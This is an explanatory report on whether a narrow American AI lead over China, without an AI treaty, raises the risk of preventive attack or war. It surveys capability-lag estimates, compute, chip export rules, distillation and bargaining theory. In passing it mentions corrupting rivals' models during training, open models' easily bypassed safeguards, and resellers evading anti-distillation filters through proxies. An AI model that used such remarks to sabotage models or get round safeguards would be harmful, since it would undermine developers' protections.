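# US–China escalation when the American AI lead is narrow and no AI treaty exists

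## What does a narrow American lead without a treaty mean?

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers. They are also nuclear-armed rivals with an open dispute over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. American companies build the best frontier models (the most capable general AI systems at a given time), and Chinese companies follow some months behind. No treaty limits what AI either country may build or how its armed forces may use it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation, contains conflicting views on whether and how this competition makes war more likely.

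The question rests on three assumptions that are less definite than they sound: the United States is ahead in AI, its lead is small, and no AI treaty binds both countries.

### The lead, the margin and the missing treaty

A country can be ahead in one part of AI and behind in another. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China. One is to build the best models. The others are to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards, and to cut corners on safety, a race both sides should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre give the United States a narrow lead in models and call its position in the other four far more precarious. American security agencies buy slowly and get no early access to new models,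 while Beijing requires its civilian technology sector to serve the military. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country.

American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and Chinese companies control about ten percent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. So the United States can be far ahead in chips while being only slightly ahead in models and behind in factories.

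The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) and McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, both hold that the ability to use AI widely matters more than the ability to build the best model. That seems right as long as the benefits of AI come slowly, as thousands of firms and military units learn to use it. It would be wrong if the best model could itself produce a much better one within months, before the follower had time to make use of its factories. An article in Lawfare also cautions against the word "race", because AI has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing. The side that is behind on a given date may still overtake the leader.

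A narrow lead is an advantage of months rather than years, small enough that the rival can expect to catch up or overtake. The lead can hold steady, with the follower matching each advance a few months later, or it can change hands. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a workshop for Canadian officials and AI researchers, lists what can narrow or widen the lead. Theft or open publication of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) narrows it, as do easy access to chips and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a better one. Strong security, limits on chip sales, and the merger of a country's AI companies into one national project widen it, and the leader might also sabotage its competitors. Much also depends on government choices. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*,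 US export controls make catching up harder or easier, and even a partial Chinese investment effort raises the odds that Beijing follows closely or unexpectedly draws level.

But a lead of a few months can hide a large gap in capability, which is what a rival fears. Suppose AI research sped up until a decade's worth of progress took four months. A country three months behind would then trail by seven or eight years of progress at the old pace.

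The absence of a treaty can also mean several things. There may be no agreed text, as was the case in November 2026. Governments may negotiate a text that one of them never signs. Or both may sign but have no way to verify that the other complies. A treaty without verification may restrain very little. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and, as Miles Brundage points out in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, blatantly violated it. Brundage is more hopeful about frontier AI. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, though they probably cannot tell from external signs alone whether those chips are doing civilian or military work. He sees some reason for optimism that combined hardware and software checks could help settle that, and he thinks it is possible to ensure compliance for frontier systems, though not for the many less advanced ones.

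Washington and Beijing talk about AI even without a treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an understanding may help in a crisis, but it doesn't limit the models either side may train.

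### The AI at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. An example would be a system that a firm could use as a remote employee in any desk job, like the "drop-in virtual workers" that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe. Writers define AGI differently, which affects their conclusions. Among Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps means a system that reasons, learns and plans on its own across many domains, and she thinks it is 15 to 30 years away. Karl Mueller adds the ability to improve itself and doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s. Brundage doubts that the term is much use, but predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. James Fearon, a political scientist, uses "AGI" for everything from current models to the most extreme hypothetical ones, so that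 his argument will hold for all of them. When two of these writers disagree about the danger, it may be partly because they have in mind different systems, arriving decades apart.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that the gap between such a system and a human might be as great as that between an adult and an insect. Fearon objects that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is a placeholder rather than a definition, and that asking what a superintelligence could *not* do is more productive. For instance, it could not predict the direction of an attack if a general had just picked that direction by tossing a coin in a closed room. These limits matter for policy because an analyst who assumes the machine can do anything physics allows is left with no option except destroying all AI research everywhere, by force if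 necessary.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that progress may speed itself up. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a sequence in which AI first takes over research tasks that take an engineer an hour, then tasks of a day or more, then the whole job of a top researcher. The developer can then run many copies at once, around the clock. The first project to reach that point with enough compute might make decades of progress in a few months. This is the main way a narrow lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Recursive self-improvement might also fall short of this. In another version of 2030 that Cass-Beggs and da Mota sketch, automation greatly helps human engineers, but their problems keep getting harder and no explosion in AI progress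 follows.

### Terms from the study of war

The remaining concepts are older than AI, and most of them come from the nuclear age.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe. For example, an American laboratory might train a model to find software flaws so that American companies can repair them. Chinese officials, seeing that the same model would help an intruder break into Chinese networks, might respond with their own model. Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, attributes the dilemma to uncertainty about what the other side has and intends. Between 1945 and 1962, such uncertainty led Washington and Moscow into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AI to create more uncertainty because progress in AI sits in private code, data and computing clusters, and can't be counted the way missiles can.

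A rising state has a commitment problem when it cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Suppose the United States, while only slightly ahead, pledged never to use superior AI to force a settlement over Taiwan. Even if the pledge were sincere, China could not enforce it once the American lead had grown, and a later president might not honor it. So China has to consider what the United States will be able to do, whatever it promises today.

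In a preventive attack, a state strikes because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later, for example by bombing a data centre a year before it opens. In a pre-emptive attack, it strikes because it believes the other side is about to attack, for example by hitting missile launchers whose crews are getting ready to fire. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring threatening AI, which Mueller would call preventive.

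Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. North Korea's arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, provided that enough of the weapons would survive a first strike.

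Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Secure second-strike forces support it because a government that could still retaliate after an attack does not have to rush. Suppose Chinese commanders came to believe that American AI could locate all of their missile submarines. In peacetime, they would probably build more submarines or decoys. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they might fear losing the submarines unless they launched the missiles first, and American commanders who suspected this would have their own reason to hurry. Fearon thinks a cold-blooded nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI improved the odds of success, and he worries more about this sort of reciprocal fear.

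### Four levels of escalation

Mueller says attacks on AI programmes vary in how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who is responsible. Hostile acts between the US and China fall into four rough levels based on how extreme they are.

1. Economic and technological pressure. This covers export controls, sanctions, tariffs and bans on investment. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper. Pressure at this level is compatible with cordial diplomacy: three days later the two presidents met on warm terms, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* recounts.

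2. Covert sabotage and cyber operations. An attacker might corrupt a model during training, cut the power to a data centre or, at the extreme, assassinate researchers. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals meet any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, would start here.

3. Limited use of force. Here armed forces act openly but for restricted aims, for instance with a missile strike on a few data centres or a clash between ships near Taiwan.

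4. General war with nuclear risk. The main forces of both countries fight, and either government may threaten or use nuclear weapons. Fearon compares such a conflict to an auction: the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear escalation may prevail over the side with the stronger army.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. An explosion at a power station belongs to the second level if nobody can prove who caused it, but proof might move it to the third. A conflict can also skip levels or start over something other than AI. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry simply because it had become a source of military and economic power.

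### Restraint or temptation

What analysts dispute is whether near-equality restrains both sides or tempts each to act before the other pulls ahead.

One argument for restraint is that a China only months behind can hope to catch up by spending, copying and stealing, all of which would be less damaging to it than fighting the United States. Mueller takes seriously the possibility that Chinese leaders would be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then be self-defeating, since China would want their results. Fearon goes further and argues that even a large lead would not let one nuclear power conquer the other or coerce it on vital matters. If he is right, neither government has a good reason to risk a war to prevent the other from gaining such a lead.

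Brundage argues, however, that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. The Cold War powers had years to develop their ideas of deterrence and set up ways to communicate. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Mueller observes that a state that had already developed AGI might also attack, to preserve its advantage, and a country only a few months ahead would have the most reason to fear losing it.

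Fearon and Brundage could both be correct, because Fearon's argument is about what AI can actually do to nuclear forces and Brundage's is about what a frightened government might believe it can do. Mueller sides with neither on the technology, and holds that leaders' beliefs and expectations matter more for deterrence than the real pace of progress. Kreps would reduce the fear by having AGI arrive quickly, with each side able to follow the other's progress, though she concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. Brundage regards speed as part of the problem because it rewards whoever skimps on safety.

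Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave open whether two superintelligence powers of roughly equal strength would settle into a stable duopoly or miscalculate their way into a catastrophic war. A duopoly might form because neither power could be confident of defeating the other without suffering badly itself. The risk of war would be highest early in the race, before any balance had formed.

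## How far ahead is the United States?

By most estimates, the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Estimates vary because the gap changes with every release and evaluators compare different models on different tests.

### Chinese models against American ones

Analysts measure the lag in months by finding the first American model that scored as high as a given Chinese model and counting the time between their release dates. The most thorough series comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one scale. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

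Comparisons between individual models are much less certain than the average. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the lag was about five months. But the margin of error on Qwen3-Max's score runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The lag would be nine months at the low end, while at the high end Alibaba would have been ahead of every released American model. Most of Epoch's data also predates 2026.

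CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The comparison covers only publicly released models. CAISI is also not neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, calls it a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The direction of any bias is unclear, because a large gap would make American industry look good, while a small one would support the case for tighter controls.

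Other trackers use percentages. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By 9 October the figure was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. These percentages are hard to interpret because they don't show how long it would take to catch up. If the leader scores 95 out of 100 on a test and the follower scores 92, the follower is 3 percent behind whether it will need a month or three years to master the questions it still gets wrong. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models are this close to full marks.

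Seven weeks later, the gap was 28 percent on another composite of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In July an earlier version, Kimi K3, had ranked third on the same index, behind two American models (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It is unclear how much of the drop is real, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could now reach nine months, but this is a loose estimate that takes a Mozilla figure of three to six months for open models and adds a guess about the effect of new restrictions.

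### Open models against closed ones

Many of the figures cited for the American lead measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. This gap differs from the gap between the two countries, though they are easy to confuse because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open and the strongest American ones are closed. Alibaba keeps its large Qwen 4 closed, and the American company Thinking Machines publishes open models. When the best open model is Chinese, China lags by no more than that model does, and may lag by less if a Chinese company has a better model it hasn't published.

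Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average, or eight points on its index. It also finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining eight points takes almost seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps, and counting back to the last closed model that an open one has matched leaves out how far the leaders have jumped since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching the only 3.4 months older GPT-5.4, while Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

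Hacking skill bears more directly on conflict than general ability does. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyber tasks and simulated networks and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Open models are also cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass, which leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In the newest result, from 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model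 on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. One of their benchmarks measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 real flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot's own launch results had looked much better. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

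Developers choose which results to publish and may train their models with public benchmarks in mind. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that holds for China as well, some of the lags above are closer to a year. But outside companies often host the open models for the private benchmarks, and a badly run copy may score lower than the original, which would exaggerate the gap.

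### What a six-month lag means

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every four months. A six-month lag is then one and a half doublings, so the leader's best model can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as the follower's can. When the leader's model can complete a ten-hour task on its own, the follower's can complete one of about three and a half hours. A year later, after three more doublings, the leader's can complete an 80-hour task and the follower's a 28-hour one. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from six and a half hours to 52. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the ratio would be only 1.8.

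The lead gives the United States a period in which only its models can do certain things. If breaking into a well-defended network takes eight hours of skilled work, the ten-hour American model can do it before China's models, which are limited to three and a half hours. At the assumed pace, China's models reach eight hours in just under five months. Once both countries' models can do a given job, being able to handle longer tasks gives the United States no further advantage in that job. Nor does it add ships or missiles, so the lead doesn't make the country 2.8 times as powerful.

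An army that needs a year to approve new software would miss that window. The defender may also patch the network. Whether any such window could be long enough to neutralise a nuclear arsenal is a separate question.

### Compute, industry and armed forces

The United States leads China by far more in compute than in models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the AI compute of their Chinese counterparts, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The shares of world compute given earlier, 70 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, imply a ratio of only seven to one, perhaps because they cover all companies in each country rather than the leading laboratories.

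Chinese chips are not close to replacing Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 petaflops (2 million billion calculations a second) at low precision, against 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200. On paper, China needs 17 to 25 of the Huawei chips to equal one R200, and each has about a fifth of the R200's memory bandwidth. China could in principle compensate by using more chips, if its factories could produce enough of them. The United States also has a weakness, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's best chips.

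China has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. An AI company still needs chips, but plentiful power makes it easier to run many inefficient chips in place of fewer efficient ones.

The balance of talent is less clear. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But Chinese AI companies have much less money to spend, with the six leading ones together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

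China may well be ahead in putting AI to use in industry. It installs more robots than the United States and has a national programme, "AI Plus", to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research and public services, as the analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models speed this up, because companies around the world adopt them and Chinese laboratories improve on one another's work. The commission still gives American models a narrow lead in capability.

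Military use is harder to compare. Chan says that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Researchers tied to the People's Liberation Army and the defence industry have published work on copying the abilities of leading models without being noticed, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. This work shows interest, but it is little evidence of what Chinese units have in service. Still, a Chinese model that is six months behind but already used by soldiers could be worth more than a better American one held up in procurement.

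### Why China stays close

Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that the United States' sixteenfold compute advantage over China should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months shorter, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because distillation is only one of the advantages of coming second. A follower can also buy older training data at a fraction of the price, or use a method that someone else has already tested.

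Chinese companies distill American models on an industrial scale. They open accounts with an American developer, send its model millions of requests and train on the replies. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic has attributed over 16 million such exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's campaign alone came to 151 million exchanges in September 2026. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

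Ordinary openness also helps developers who are behind catch up, and no export control can stop it. Researchers gossip, change jobs and work out each other's methods from public information, and they try harder once they know that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories soon had reasoning models of their own.

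Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the complete model and immediately eliminate the lag on it. But the thief would still need chips to run it for millions of users or for a large military operation, and wouldn't have the next model.

Another possible explanation for the missing six and a half months is that Chinese engineers, short of chips, have learned to use compute more efficiently, as DeepSeek is famous for doing. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to innovate faster. That is plausible, but IFP had little evidence for calibrating its distillation estimate. If efficiency explains part of the missing time, stopping distillation will widen the gap by less than IFP's figure implies.

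American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to catch extraction. Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers are getting 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI's own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in under 1 percent. Chinese resellers get around these defenses by offering access through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding ability, because customers have to see the code and the actions the model takes, and a rival can check copied work by running it. Coding is therefore the hardest ability to protect, and it is also the most important, because a laboratory would need it to automate AI research.

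Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and ending distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and the top of its range is well above the 13 to 14 months that ChinaTalk expects if China could gain nothing from following American labs. By either estimate, the lead might no longer be narrow.

### Chip rules and actual sales

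The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's Rubin chips, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which also face a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

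The United States approved the sale of far more Nvidia H200 chips to China than were delivered. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent received permission to buy more than 400,000, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. But on 14 July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

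Beijing caused much of the delay because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. It let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

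Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them there and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Renting had been the easier route for Chinese companies. They could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). When BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced the rule of 16 November, it said the aim was to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

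The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that this equals about 750 H200s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

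The effect is not yet visible in the measurements, because Chinese developers trained their late-2026 models under the old rules. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, while DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei hardware. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China could restrict the supply of minerals that chipmakers need.

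### How each government could misjudge the gap

All of these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's author adds about two months to the American lead. If this personal estimate is right, Chinese officials who rely on public results think they are closer than they are, and a sudden release or a leak could alarm them.

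Washington also can't be sure it knows about every strong Chinese model. A Chinese company or military institute could train one secretly, though limits on its compute make this less likely. Both governments have spies, and public indexes don't include what they find, but intelligence about a few laboratories may be as incomplete as the benchmarks.

People on both sides also have reasons to favour particular numbers. A 3 percent gap suits a Chinese state newspaper. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States shouldn't slow down because it was only "six to nine months ahead of China". The same lead could instead be a reason to slow down, since a rival that relies on following the leader's work would also slow somewhat.

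Models that all score near 100 on a saturated test look alike even if one of them can do far more, so a growing lead doesn't show in the scores. When new tests replace the saturated ones, a gap that built up over months may seem to open in a week. An official in Beijing who followed only the Artificial Analysis index would have seen China fall from third place in July to 18 points behind the leader in November, and could not have told from the scores whether the Americans had pulled away or the test had changed.

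## Why might a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that know this still fight. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree to them at the start. A theory of war therefore has to explain what stops them from making that deal. Thirty years later, Fearon doubted that AI could undo nuclear deterrence.

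Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do each country damage worth 10. War is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker, so any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still miss such a deal. The first is that each government knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. American laboratories that keep their best models in-house create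 a similar difficulty. If Washington demonstrated a model that could break into Chinese military networks, China would learn which weaknesses to fix.

The second reason is the commitment problem, the main explanation for preventive attack. It can cause a war even when both governments know exactly how strong the other is.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years, in present values. (A stake that yields 1 every year is worth about this much if each year counts for a tenth less than the one before.) If they fight, the winner takes everything. The declining state would have a 0.45 probability of winning a war today and a lower one from next year.

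Fighting now gives the declining state 0.45 × 10, or 4.5, minus the cost of war. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole of this year's stake, which is worth 1. After that, the rival is stronger and has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting later, which is the declining state's new chance of winning times 9, minus the cost of war. If that amount is negative, the declining state's threat to fight is not credible and it gets nothing more.

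| Cost of war | Later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 1.8 | Fight |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 3.6 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |

In the first row, both states would do better under a deal that gave the declining state 30 percent of the future stake than in a war now. Waiting under that deal would be worth 3.7 to the declining state and 6.3 to its rival, which would get only 4.5 from a war now (at the same cost of 1). But by next year the declining state could get only 0.8 by fighting, so the rival could cut its promised share from 2.7 to 0.8 without provoking a war. The declining state attacks because it foresees this and no court or police force exists to hold the rival to the deal.

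If war costs 1, the declining state does better by fighting now whenever its later chance of winning would fall below about 0.39. That is a drop of just over six percentage points. Such a small drop is enough because nine-tenths of the stake's value comes after the shift, so the rival has little to give before it. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If power shifted slowly enough for half of the stake's value to come first, the rival could give up to 5 in the meantime, and the declining state would wait even if its chance of winning still fell to 0.20.

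If the later chance is 0.20, attacking stops being worthwhile once the losses from war exceed 3.5, about a third of the whole stake.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. For patient states, if war destroys a tenth of what they are fighting over, the chance of winning has to shift by more than 11 percentage points to make a preventive war rational. The shift has to exceed 50 points if war destroys a third, and no shift is large enough if war destroys half or more.

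A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of anything the United States and China dispute. But a strike might not lead to nuclear war, and the attacker would have to guess how likely that was. Suppose that in the example the attacker loses 0.5 from the attack itself and would lose 100 more in a nuclear war. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war brings the expected loss to 1.5, and the declining state with a later chance of 0.20 should still attack. A 5 percent chance brings it to 5.5, and the state should wait. Nobody can tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk in a crisis that has never happened, so two careful advisers could give opposite recommendations.

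### What the theory leaves out of the usual picture

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914 Germany and Austria worried that a growing Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. China might similarly fear that the United States will dictate a settlement over Taiwan, without expecting American troops to land on its coast.

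Openness is also only a partial remedy, because it would help with bluffing and miscalculation but can make a commitment problem worse when a government sees clearly how far it is about to fall behind. Kreps hopes that fast and visible progress towards AGI would calm both sides by reducing uncertainty. But Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it grew confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

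A rising state can reassure its rivals better by giving up some of its future strength than by making promises. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory often let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack. An AI leader could do the same by limiting its own compute or giving its rival access to its models. American policy has mostly done the opposite, since export controls aim to limit China's compute.

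Powell also describes another reason a state might attack: deterring its rival year after year would cost more than eliminating the threat. This seems less relevant to AI so far. Companies pay for most of the data centres because they expect to make money from them, so the race burdens governments less than a purely military build-up would.

The theory treats each state as a single rational actor, but real governments are not. Fearon himself thinks irrationality and domestic politics matter a great deal. He also doubts that fear of decline alone caused the First World War, though it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

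### Burdette and Demelash on AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. RAND published a later version. Their four variables, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

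A state is most likely to launch a preventive attack if its leaders expect the shift in power to be large, fast and lasting. An attack is less tempting if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. Recursive self-improvement could make the shift too fast for it to do so.

There are good reasons to expect AI to shift military power slowly. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm has to pass through factories, production processes and thousands of decisions before any army can use it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that competing armies adapt to one another, so even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy strategic victories. Software is a partial exception, because a model that can find and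 exploit flaws in a rival's networks needs no new factory, but one successful operation against a network falls far short of winning a war.

How well prevention would work depends on the method. Export controls are a nonviolent method, and a government would normally exhaust such measures before using missiles. An attack on data centres would work best if the rival depended on a few large sites. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

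An attack would leave much of an AI programme intact. Engineers would keep their knowledge, and a company could store copies of its model weights in many places. But AI advances so quickly that even a short delay could be valuable to the attacker. Losing its main data centres for a year would set the United States back by more than its present lead in models. Losing the same amount of compute would hurt China more, since it has about a seventh as much.

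An attack risks retaliation, lost trade and escalation to nuclear war. These risks are lower for an untraceable cyberattack than for a missile strike, so a worried government has reason to begin with sabotage. Such an attack is hard to deter. Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues lists three ways to avert an attack on an AGI programme: protecting facilities, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival something better than attacking, such as a share in the technology. Threats of retaliation are the least useful of the three against covert sabotage, because the victim has to know whom to punish.

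Finally, leaders who believe that war is coming anyway will think that waiting only delays the losses. Taiwan matters most to the argument here, because if officials in Beijing became convinced that the United States would fight over the island within a few years, they would have less reason to let American AI improve in the meantime.

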